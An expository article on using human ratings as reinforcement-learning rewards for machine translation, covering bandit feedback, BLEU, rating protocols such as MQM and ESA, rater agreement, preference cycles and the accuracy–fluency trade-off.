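# Human ratings as rewards for machine translation when many translations are acceptable

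## How a translation system learns from ratings

Neural networks now do most machine translation. Developers usually train a network by collecting sentences that people have already translated and adjusting the network until it gives those human versions (reference translations) a high probability. Another method, reinforcement learning, uses rewards for the system's own output and needs no reference translations. The system translates a sentence, a person rates the result, and training adjusts the system to produce translations that earn better ratings.

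Most sentences have many acceptable translations, meaning ones a competent reader would accept as correct for the purpose. People rate these differently from one another, and the same person may rate the same translation differently a week later, so it is not obvious what number the system should maximise.

### One sentence through the loop

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) reproduces an example from Facebook, which invited users to rate its machine translations from one to five stars. The system had translated the German sentence "Heftiges Gewitter über der Hauptstadt" as "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital".

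For each German sentence in training, the system draws one English translation at random, favouring those to which it currently assigns higher probability. A person rates that translation. An update then changes the system's parameters, typically making the translation more probable if its rating is above the running average and less probable if it is below.

The system in this loop is a *policy*, a probability distribution over the possible translations of an input. It writes word by word, and the probability of a whole translation $y$ of an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the input and on the words already written:

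$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training can change. A *reward function* $r(x,y)$ is a rule that gives exactly one number to each pair of input and translation. Training looks for the parameters with the highest *expected reward*, the average reward of translations sampled from the policy, over all the inputs in a collection $D$:

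$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, r(x,y) \,\right]$$

In an invented example, the policy gives probability 0.5 to "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", 0.3 to "Violent storm over the capital" and 0.2 to "Heavy weather about the main city". Their rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 1, 0.75 and 0.25. The expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.775. If training moves a probability of 0.1 from the third translation to the first, the expected reward rises to 0.85.

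Nobody can compute that sum for a real system. For a sentence of twenty words and a vocabulary of 50,000, Nguyen and colleagues put the number of possible outputs at about 10<sup>94</sup>, and the person rates only one of them. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler finds out what the chosen arm pays and nothing about the other arms. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) set out a method for learning from such feedback in the statistical systems that preceded neural ones. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) extended it to neural networks.

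A rating gives the system little information. Two stars for "Heavy weather about the main city" do not show which word was wrong or what the right one would have been. The policy also has to try different translations, because if it puts nearly all its probability on one, it will keep showing that one and learn nothing about the others. But if it spreads its probability evenly, it will show people gibberish. Researchers therefore normally start with a system that has already learned from reference translations, and use ratings to improve it or adapt it to a new kind of text.

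### What made ratings attractive

The main reason to use ratings, despite how little information they give per sentence, is that they cost less than reference translations. A reference translation requires a skilled translator, while a bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than anyone could write one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a platform may get ratings from its own users for free, which they hoped would help languages with little translated text. Kreutzer and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a system might not need to ask for ratings, since it could infer a judgement from what users do with a translated web page. These proposals assume that a large quantity of feedback can make up for how little each judgement conveys.

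In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues complained that human evaluations of translation systems took weeks or months and used labour that couldn't be reused. They wanted a formula to replace the judges. Ratings take less work to collect than reference translations, but more than scores from a formula, which also has another advantage in training.

### Rewards from rules, from a formula and from people

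In a game such as Go, the rules determine whether a finished game is a win or a loss, so the reward does not depend on who checks the board or what mood they are in.

BLEU, the formula that Papineni's group proposed, gives translation something of the same kind. It measures the overlap of word sequences between a system's output and one or more reference translations. For single words, and for sequences of two, three and four words, it takes the proportion of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference. A repeated sequence counts only as often as it occurs in some single reference, so that "the the the the the the the" earns 2/7 rather than full marks against "The cat is on the mat". The score is the geometric mean of the four proportions $p_1$ to $p_4$, multiplied by a penalty for brevity:

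$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

$BP$ is 1 if the output is longer than the references and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the closest references.

BLEU can be unreliable for single sentences. If the reference is "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", then "Violent storm over the capital" shares three of its five words but no four-word sequence, so $p_4$ is zero and the whole score is zero. (Researchers who score single sentences add a small correction to avoid this.) Papineni and colleagues knew of the problem and meant the score for whole test sets, where these errors average out. The score also depends on the choice of references. In their experiments, one human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. But once the references are fixed, BLEU is a reward function in the strict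 sense, because it always gives the same pair of input and translation the same score.

The early experiments with bandit feedback used simulated ratings. Sokolov and colleagues computed BLEU against reference translations and gave the learning system only the score, not the references. With similar feedback, Kreutzer and colleagues adapted a French–English system from parliamentary debates to news commentary and TED talks, gaining 4.08 and 5.89 BLEU points respectively. This is good evidence that one number per translation can be enough to learn from when the number is dependable, but it is no evidence about learning from human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues observed that all the work of this kind they knew of assumed that the system receives exactly the score it should optimise, an assumption they called "highly unrealistic".

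In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) wrote that human rewards are "not well-defined functions, but complex and inconsistent signals", because an input sentence generally has many correct translations and people may judge each one differently, depending on the context and on who they are.

When two readers give the same translation of the same input different ratings, say four stars and two, the symbol $r(x,y)$ in the objective has no single value. Having many acceptable translations doesn't cause this problem, since a reward function could give all of them full marks. Nguyen and colleagues noted in a footnote that their raters were random, so the reward should be read as an expected reward, an average over the ratings that people might give. This fixes the notation but doesn't specify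 whose ratings go into the average, or under what conditions those people gave them.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) extended the claim from translation to language generation in general, including summaries and dialogue, where the range of acceptable outputs is even wider. They contrasted these tasks with ones such as turning a question into a database query, where perhaps only one query returns the right answer. They also remarked that the interface through which people give feedback influences the reward function the system learns from.

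### Three ways to ask for a judgement

The simplest interface collects a *direct rating*, a score for a single translation. The Heidelberg raters saw a German statement and an English translation, and scored the translation from 1 ("Very Bad") to 5 ("Very Good"). The instructions did not define what made a translation good. Other scales describe what the scores mean. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used a scale from 0 to 6 with a description for every second score. A 4, for instance, means that the translation keeps most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes.

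A *pairwise preference* is a choice of the better of two translations. The Heidelberg version also allowed "no preference". WMT, an influential annual machine translation conference, used this kind of ranking as its official evaluation method from 2008 to 2016, then replaced it with direct ratings from 0 to 100. A preference doesn't score either translation, so it can't show whether both were excellent or both were dreadful. To train on preferences directly, Kreutzer and colleagues therefore had to rewrite the objective as an expectation over pairs of translations.

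In *error marking*, raters highlight the faulty spans in a translation and grade how serious each fault is. The best-known scheme is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which raters also record the type of error, such as a mistranslation or an omission. Freitag and colleagues argued that raters implicitly tally faults whenever they give a score, so it is better to make the tally explicit. In their version, a major error adds 5 points to the score, a minor one adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse adds 25, and a purely subjective objection adds nothing. A translation with one mistranslated noun, one clumsy phrase and one wrong style of quotation mark thus scores 6.1, where 0 is perfect.

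These weights are now the usual ones, and *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), for example, lists the same values. The weight of 5 for a major error is still a convention. Freitag's group tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose the one that best balanced stable rankings of systems with clear differences between them. A translation with one major error would beat one with four minor errors if the weight were 3, but it loses at 5.

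Adding up errors also has odd effects on single segments. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) note that repeating a text with two major errors doubles its penalty from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse. In one of their examples, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data. The German verb form has two parts, so the rater marked one mistake twice. Under their own scheme, ESA, raters mark major and minor errors without naming the type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. The rater gave the burrata translation a score of 70.

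Both schemes are in current use. According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), professional translators applied ESA to the output of the systems in WMT's 2024 competition, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) bases its human annotation on MQM. But error marking removes much of the price advantage that made ratings appealing. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can cost up to about ten times as much as rating it directly.

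### Measuring agreement

How far raters agree is a question with two halves. *Inter-rater agreement* is agreement between different people. *Intra-rater agreement* is a person's agreement with their own earlier ratings, which researchers measure by slipping the same translation in twice. The usual statistic for both in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the items. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Negative values mean that raters disagree more than they would by chance.

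*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into 0 or 1. The items could represent translations, with 1 meaning "acceptable". Meg and Owen agree on six items and disagree on four. Of their twenty verdicts, fourteen are 0s and six are 1s, so pairing the verdicts at random would produce an average of 14 × 6 / 19, or about 4.42, mismatches. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4.42, or about 0.095, which means their agreement is barely better than chance.

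For ratings on a numerical scale, alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a disagreement between one star and five counts sixteen times as much as one between one star and two. Marked errors need another variant of alpha because raters decide where a faulty span begins and ends. The 2026 study that used MQM lists such a variant among its checks.

*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) repeats Krippendorff's rules of thumb for inter-rater alpha: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 is about the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. The Heidelberg star ratings had an alpha of 0.23 before any clean-up, which makes them unusable by that standard. But the standard may be too strict for translation ratings. It suits people who apply a shared coding scheme, where disagreement means that someone made a mistake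 or the scheme is faulty, whereas two careful readers can disagree about a translation because they want different things from it.

As *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out, alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error, so a strict rater and an erratic one can both lower it. Strictness, at least, is simple to correct with a *standardised rating*, which is the score minus the rater's mean, divided by the rater's standard deviation. For raters with a standard deviation of one, three stars becomes +1 if the rater averages two stars and −1 if the rater averages four.

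## Why a translation has no single reward value

Translation researchers had long assumed that a sentence has many correct translations, but they had no estimate of how many until Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, built a tool for writing them down. An annotator types the alternatives for a short phrase, saves them as a set and reuses the set in longer phrases. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano", the alternatives for "primer ministro" include "prime minister", "premier", "PM" and "head of government", and the set fits into two patterns, "the Italian ..." and "the ... of Italy". These four titles and two patterns make eight phrases, and every other part of the sentence that can vary multiplies the total again. The result is a network in which each path from start to finish is one translation.

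Annotators built such networks for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. A single annotator's network held a median of 1.5 million English translations per Arabic sentence and 5.2 million per Chinese sentence. Pooling all the annotators' networks raised the medians to 21 billion and 26 billion. Dreyer and Marcu then let the software join pieces from different annotators, such as one person's "the approval level" and another's "was practically zero", which raised the medians to 210 billion and 850 billion.

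These counts are rough. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the 1,836 routes closest to a collection of human and machine translations. For 90% of the routes, at least one speaker called the English grammatical. That is a lenient test, so many of the billions must be poor English. The networks also omit good translations. On average, an independent human translation needed edits amounting to 19% of its length to match the nearest route for Arabic, and 34% for Chinese. About half of those edits were minor, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that". Even so, discarding nine in ten routes would leave billions per sentence.

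When so many translations are acceptable, people can prefer different ones. "PM" and "head of government" are both correct, but a tabloid editor may prefer the first and a government lawyer the second.

### What a rating depends on

Let $R$ be the rating that a person gives a translation on one occasion. It depends on more than the input and the translation:

$$R = f(x, y, h, c) + \varepsilon$$

Here $h$ is the rater and $c$ is the context, which includes the purpose of the translation, the instructions and the surrounding text. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the chance variation between ratings when the same person judges the same translation again under the same conditions, and it averages to zero. A reward function $r(x,y)$ does not take $h$ or $c$ as inputs, so it can match every rating only if the rater, the context and chance make no difference.

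*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing arguments "hidden context". This is anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, which is trained to predict that feedback.

The choice of rater matters even when everyone has the same instructions. In *A Graph-based Strategy to Streamline Translation Quality Assessments* (Pighin, Formiga and Màrquez, 2012), 16 native Spanish speakers compared pairs of translations of ten English sentences, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. They judged only how much of the information each translation conveyed correctly. In a fifth of the comparisons, none of the three possible answers won a majority, though the usual rate may be lower because the ten sentences included especially difficult ones. The researchers chose this criterion after a pilot of five, including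 fluency and general "goodness", because raters agreed most when they used it. Other criteria would presumably have split the raters more often.

Specifying the rater and the context would fix this. A system that serves a single client could learn from that client's ratings alone, which would leave only the client's own inconsistency. That inconsistency can be considerable, as Kreutzer and colleagues reported a mean intra-rater alpha of only 0.40 for the Heidelberg star ratings.

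Averaging repeated ratings reduces chance variation. If the chance terms are independent, the average of nine ratings has a third of the standard deviation of a single rating. But repeated ratings don't remove a difference between two people, because each person's average converges to a different value. The distinction between context and chance also depends partly on what is recorded. For example, a rater's tiredness counts as chance until someone records the time of day. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore treat random error as another part of the hidden context.

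Even a perfectly consistent rater with a clear purpose may have trouble ranking translations. Many are tied. Of the 11,292 translations in the corpus that Pighin's group assembled, about 41% dropped out of the ranking as separate items because they were identical to another translation or tied with it. A reward function can give tied translations the same number. Two translations are harder to score when each is better in a different respect, such as when one preserves a detail and the other reads well. The Heidelberg raters told Kreutzer and colleagues that weighing different types of error against each other was among the hardest parts of giving star ratings.

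It is tempting to treat such cases as ties too, but they behave differently. Suppose a reader can't choose between A and B, and someone then corrects a misplaced comma in A. If the two had been exactly equal, A should now be better. A reader who still can't choose wasn't treating them as equal, and no assignment of numbers can reproduce that attitude, because a number that equals $r(B)$ exceeds it after any increase. (The reader may just not care about commas, so the test is convincing only for improvements that the reader does notice.)

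Some raters also make contradictory choices that no set of scores could reproduce. Pighin and colleagues had one annotator per source sentence compare six translations in pairs. In 9.72% of cases, the choices formed a cycle, such as A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Pighin and colleagues took this low figure as a sign of consistency, but the annotators judged at most about six of the fifteen possible pairs, so many contradictions could not have appeared.

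### Three raters and no winner

A group can go round in a circle even if none of its members does. In this invented example, three raters score three translations of one sentence from one to five stars:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean, counting rater 1 twice | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.75 |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce these majority choices, because it would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$.

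Carelessness and differences in strictness do not explain this disagreement. Each rater might give the same scores every time, and because each gives one 3, one 4 and one 5, standardising the ratings changes nothing. The three translations have the same mean rating, so training a system on the means does not favour any of them. Yet whichever translation the system shows, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative.

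Social choice theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. The contradiction above shows that no reward model can represent a cycle. Conversely, without cycles or ties, the outputs can be sorted from best to worst and given descending scores.

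Liu and colleagues also showed that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of outputs grows. They assumed at least three raters, each with a strict ranking of all the outputs drawn at random, with better outputs tending to rank higher. Under this model, a sentence with billions of acceptable translations would almost certainly have a cycle somewhere among its outputs. But the model excludes ties, which are common among translations, and a single cycle among three outputs that nobody would choose is enough to satisfy the theorem. The result makes it implausible that one score could reproduce every majority choice, but it doesn't establish how often the failures would affect translations that a good system might produce.

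Real judgements of translation systems also contain cycles. In *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, Lopez (2012) found that only nine of 25 sets of human rankings from the 2010 and 2011 WMT competitions were free of cycles. Eight of those nine compared at most eight systems. Lopez wrote that there was "simply no sensible way" to order the French–English systems of 2010. These results are about whole systems rather than translations of one sentence, and different people judged different sentences for each pair of systems. Some margins in the French–English cycles were a single vote, so chance probably explains part of the pattern.

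### The average rating as a reward function

The obvious objection is that a reward function doesn't have to reproduce every choice or every rating. It could return the average. This is the reading that Nguyen and colleagues gave in their footnote, and in symbols it is

$$\bar r_P(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{(h,c) \sim P}\left[\, f(x,y,h,c) \,\right]$$

where $P$ is a distribution over raters and contexts. Chance variation has disappeared, since it averages zero. What remains is a reward function in the strict sense. It can also be learned. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to ratings by least squares recovers the average over the hidden context, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

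The objection is mathematically correct, but it depends on $P$, which the input and the translation do not determine. In the invented example, counting rater 1 twice represents a population in which people with that rater's tastes are twice as common. This turns a three-way tie into a win for A, and counting rater 2 twice instead would make B win.

Nguyen and colleagues had to choose a population of raters. They treated expert ratings as the "gold standard" to optimise and non-expert ratings as possibly skewed. But to measure how much ratings vary, they used scores that non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had given to translations from WMT, and they treated the average of those scores as the true score. Both choices are defensible, but averaging expert ratings gives a different reward function from averaging the ratings of Mechanical Turk workers.

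If a developer doesn't choose a population of raters, the reward reflects whoever happens to respond. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is slightly convenient for the majority but harms the students who need the money. Similarly, a translation service whose raters mostly want the gist of a web page could fail people who translate medical instructions.

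An average also hides how much raters disagree. In the data that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, a translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily have individual ratings anywhere from 20 to 80. A translation that everyone finds mediocre may therefore get the same reward as one that half the readers love and half can't use.

Even for a fixed population of raters, there is more than one way to combine their judgements. Suppose two raters each give translation A four stars and B three, while a third gives A one star and B five. The mean favours B, at about 3.67 to A's 3, but a majority vote favours A, because two of the three raters prefer it. If these were the raters' only scores, standardising them by rater would also favour A, because each rater's higher score would become +1 and the lower one −1.

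Two ordinary ways of training a reward model can produce the same split. Least-squares regression on scores approximates the mean score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual method for learning from pairwise preferences instead orders outputs by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an output to the alternatives. With only two translations, the one most people prefer ranks first. Trained on the same three people's opinions, regression would therefore score B higher, while the preference model would score A higher. Lopez found a related case in real data, where a 2011 English–Czech system beat each of its competitors head-to-head but came third by the official score, which counted ties as successes and pooled comparisons against different opponents.

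The expected rating is a well-defined function once someone has decided whose ratings count, in which contexts, and how to combine them. The statement that human rewards are not well-defined functions is therefore too strong if it means that no such function exists, but it is right if it means that the input and the translation alone don't determine the reward. Kreutzer and colleagues came closer to the narrower claim in 2020, when they wrote that the real world rarely offers a single, clearly defined reward function that it would be enough to optimise.

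### Full marks for every acceptable translation

Another proposal is to give every acceptable translation full marks, so that differences of taste between them no longer matter.

HyTER, the metric that gave Dreyer and Marcu's paper its name, finds the translation in the network that is closest to the system's output, counts the word edits needed to turn one into the other, and divides by length. Every translation in the network scores a perfect 0, whether it has "PM" or "head of government". For single sentences, the correlation between HyTER scores and the amount of correction that experienced annotators had found necessary was about 0.64 for Arabic and 0.71 for Chinese, against 0.51 and 0.46 for BLEU with one reference. BLEU with four references reached 0.68 for Arabic, slightly better than HyTER, and 0.61 for Chinese. The networks took each annotator two hours or more per sentence, so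 for training on any scale a developer would have to ask people for a yes or no instead.

The proposal removes some disputes, because two editors who disagree about style may still agree that both versions are acceptable. But people can still disagree about where to set the threshold for acceptability. For example, one path in the HyTER networks reads "he said that withdrawing US force without promoting security would be cataclysmic". The metric would give this sentence a perfect score, but all three English speakers judged it ungrammatical because "force" should be "forces". It is good enough for a reader who only wants to know what the man said, but a newspaper couldn't print it.

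Even people with the same instructions agree only partly on the threshold. In the second stage of Pighin and colleagues' study, two annotators decided whether each translation was adequate. Their Cohen's kappa, an agreement statistic read much like alpha, was 0.56 on a shared set of 66 translations. The paper does not make fully clear whether this figure describes the yes-or-no verdicts or three-way comparisons of the same translations, so it is only a loose guide.

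The threshold can change which translation wins. Suppose the reward is the share of raters who accept a translation, in the population where rater 1 counts twice. At a threshold of three stars, everyone accepts everything, so A, B and C tie. At four stars, A and B tie at 75% and C gets 50%. At five stars, A wins with 50%, and B and C get 25% each. Someone has to choose the threshold as well as the population, and a low threshold gives an excellent translation no more reward than a passable one.

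### Accuracy and naturalness

People usually want a translation to preserve the meaning of the original and to read as if it had been written in the target language. Researchers call these qualities accuracy (or adequacy) and naturalness (or fluency). *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) gives three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", each with a score out of 25 for each quality, derived from marked errors.

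| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 | 49.0 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 | 48.0 |

The first translation uses "gave" instead of "issued", which is natural but less exact. The third uses the right verb, but in a past tense that Germans typically use for it only in formal writing. Their scores have the same sum, although the first is more natural and the third more accurate. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the first translation gets the highest reward when the weight on accuracy is below about 0.19, the third when it is above about 0.71, and the second in between.

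Among translations of the same sentence, the more accurate ones tend to be less fluent. Yet earlier researchers often reported that accuracy and fluency go together so closely that raters can hardly separate them. Lim and colleagues explain the conflict as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups that make up the pool. Easy sentences get translations that are both accurate and fluent, and hard ones get translations that are neither, so the two qualities can rise together across a collection. In WMT data with expert error marks, the correlation was +0.39 over the whole collection but negative for most individual sentences. In a collection of learners' translations, ratings of the two qualities were practically uncorrelated overall but again negatively correlated within most sentences.

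Selection explains part of this trade-off. If two translations are about equally good overall, one that is better in one respect has to be worse in another. Lim and colleagues use a version of this argument to predict the trade-off. The trade-off still matters for a system choosing between acceptable translations, because those translations are also about equally good overall.

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue that the conflict is close to inevitable. They define the accuracy of a system as the negative of its average distance in meaning from the source or a reference translation. Naturalness, in their theory, is a property of everything the system writes. If $q_\pi$ is the distribution of all the text that policy $\pi$ produces, and $\rho$ is the distribution of text that people write in the target language, then

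$$N(\pi) = -D(q_\pi, \rho)$$

where $D$ is a distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell its output from ordinary writing. Such a system can be useless, for instance if it ignores its input and returns a random English sentence.

A system with the highest possible accuracy is also perfectly natural only if $q_\pi$ equals $\rho$. But $q_\pi$ depends on the source language and on the texts people happened to submit, whereas natural English should be the same whether the original was German or Japanese. The two distributions could match only by a remarkable coincidence. Flamich and colleagues define $A(N)$ as the best accuracy any system can achieve with naturalness of at least $N$, and prove that it never rises as $N$ rises. If $D$ is convex in its first argument, the curve is also concave, so each further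 equal gain in naturalness lowers the best achievable accuracy by at least as much as the last.

The theorem shows only that the best possible accuracy can't rise as the naturalness requirement gets stricter, since a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. Accuracy that stayed flat would also satisfy the theorem. The case for an actual trade-off therefore depends on the argument from coincidence, which requires a standard of naturalness that is independent of the source language. If natural English were defined as whatever the most accurate system writes, there would be no trade-off. The size of the trade-off also depends on how strict the standard of accuracy is. Flamich and colleagues give the example "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" loses the information that the teacher is a woman, and "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. They acknowledge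 that no metric they know of explicitly tests for distinctions this fine.

To plot the tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness, researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to generate 1,024 German translations of each sentence in WMT's 2024 English–German test. For each of a wide range of weights, they picked the translation with the highest weighted sum of an accuracy score and a naturalness score, which was a language model's estimate of how probable the German was. Accuracy fell as naturalness rose. But choosing by weighted sums can never produce an upward-sloping curve, so the result shows little more than that no single set of translations was best on both measures.

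Human error marks for the systems in the 2024 competition show that accuracy and fluency improved together among the weaker systems. Among the best, the more accurate systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. The translation company Unbabel had tuned its system to Comet, a metric that Flamich and colleagues class as a measure of accuracy. The system led on automatic metrics and people judged it strong on accuracy, but its fluency suffered and they rated other systems higher.

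Selecting the best systems on any two measures will produce some of this pattern, so it helps to look at all the systems. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) did so using five sets of expert error marks from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of the pairs of systems, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. Any single score has to favor either accuracy or fluency when ranking those pairs.

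A single score is still possible. Flamich and colleagues used one to select candidates, and each weight gave them one point on the curve. But a single score can't suit people who need different points. Flamich and colleagues suggest that scientific and legal texts call for accuracy, while literary translation may benefit from a more natural flow. Also, no choice of weight lets a person who rates one translation at a time notice that the system begins every third sentence with "moreover", because each of those sentences may be natural alone. In Flamich and colleagues' theory, such a habit lowers the system's naturalness.

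A score may also favour one quality without anyone having intended it. Shayegh and colleagues found that the usual MQM total ordered pairs of systems in the same way as accuracy alone 96% of the time, on average, and in the same way as fluency alone 76% of the time. The systems differed more in accuracy than in fluency, so accuracy had more influence on the order. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, measure this balance as

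$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the systems' accuracy and fluency penalties. With the variances that Shayegh and colleagues report, $\beta$ was about 0.84 for English–German in 2023 and 0.69 in 2024, when different systems took part. The 2025 paper had treated part of this imbalance as a bias to remove. Shayegh and Kazemi gave up that aim, because nobody knows what a representative set of systems would look like. They let the evaluator choose $\beta$ instead, and then reweight the systems as little as possible to reach it.

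## How the rater and the working conditions change the rating

The formula for a rating includes the rater and the context but doesn't show how much either matters. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by giving several professional translators the same text and comparing the errors they mark.

Two people may rate the same translation differently because one of them clicked through without reading properly, or read carefully but missed an error they would accept if someone pointed it out. Attention checks and second readings can reduce both problems. The two people may also have noticed the same wording and judged it differently. Checks and second readings can't remove that disagreement, because neither person has made a mistake.

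### Leniency

Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked four of eBay's in-house translators to check 41 sentences that Microsoft's system had translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. When they could see the English source, the four translators marked 17, 23, 26 and 48 errors. Their average ratings ranged from 3.3 to 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

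In a second test, the same four people judged 83 other sentences, each translated by both Microsoft and DeepL. All four rated DeepL higher. But the strictest translator gave DeepL an average of 4.3, the same average the most lenient gave Microsoft. If the strictest had rated only DeepL and the most lenient only Microsoft, the systems would have looked equally good.

A rater may not be equally strict about everything, so a developer may not be able to measure leniency once and subtract it. The translator who was most lenient towards Microsoft in the second test had been the second strictest in the first, with an average of 3.6. This is only weak evidence, since it comes from four people and a few pages of text.

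*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) used far more data, with nearly 140,000 segment ratings by professionals who regularly use MQM. Raters of the same items often had different score distributions. After inspecting the marks, the researchers suspected that the raters differed in harshness rather than making mistakes, since one rater may call an error minor and another may call it major. Under the usual weights, that choice changes the penalty from 1 to 5.

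Raters can also give similar total penalties while applying different standards. Freitag and colleagues found that each rater's average penalty was within 20% of the overall mean for English–German and within 30% for Chinese–English. But one English–German rater marked relatively few accuracy errors and many cases of awkward style, while another hardly used the "awkward" category.

Such differences matter less for ranking whole systems than for scoring single translations. In the 2024 data, Riley and colleagues compared the order in which pairs of raters placed the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Over all the documents that two raters shared, tau averaged 0.85 for English–Chinese and 0.69 for English–German. For single documents, it averaged 0.29 and 0.40. A policy in training receives a rating for one translation at a time, so the single-document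 figures are closer to its situation. Uniform strictness can't explain these lower figures, because deducting the same amount from every translation doesn't change their order.

### Expertise and time

The most striking evidence on expertise and time comes from Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. They took English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition, produced by seven leading systems and one human translator, and compared three groups of raters:

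| Raters | Protocol | Median minutes per segment | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's original raters | ESA | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house raters | ESA, with added examples | 2.46 | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators | RATE | 6.31 | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house raters were native Russian speakers with verified advanced English, but didn't need a degree or experience in translation. For the third group, the researchers chose 13 professional translators through editing tests and interviews. These translators earned twice the hourly wage of the in-house raters and used a new protocol, RATE, with 11 error types, five severity levels and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

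The first two groups used nearly the same protocol, yet the second found five times as many errors. This suggests that the difference came from the raters and the time they took. The study can't separate these two factors, because the in-house raters both met stricter requirements and worked more slowly. They may also have taken longer partly because they found more errors, since each one takes a while to mark. The difference between the second and third groups is harder to attribute to any single cause, because the people, pay, time and protocol all changed. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to have the same raters use every protocol.

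Changing the raters also changed the scores. On ESA's 0-to-100 scale, WMT's raters gave their lowest-scoring system an average of 78.23, while the in-house raters gave their highest-scoring system an average of 76.01. A reward model trained on one group's scores would therefore treat translations as poor when the other group considered them good.

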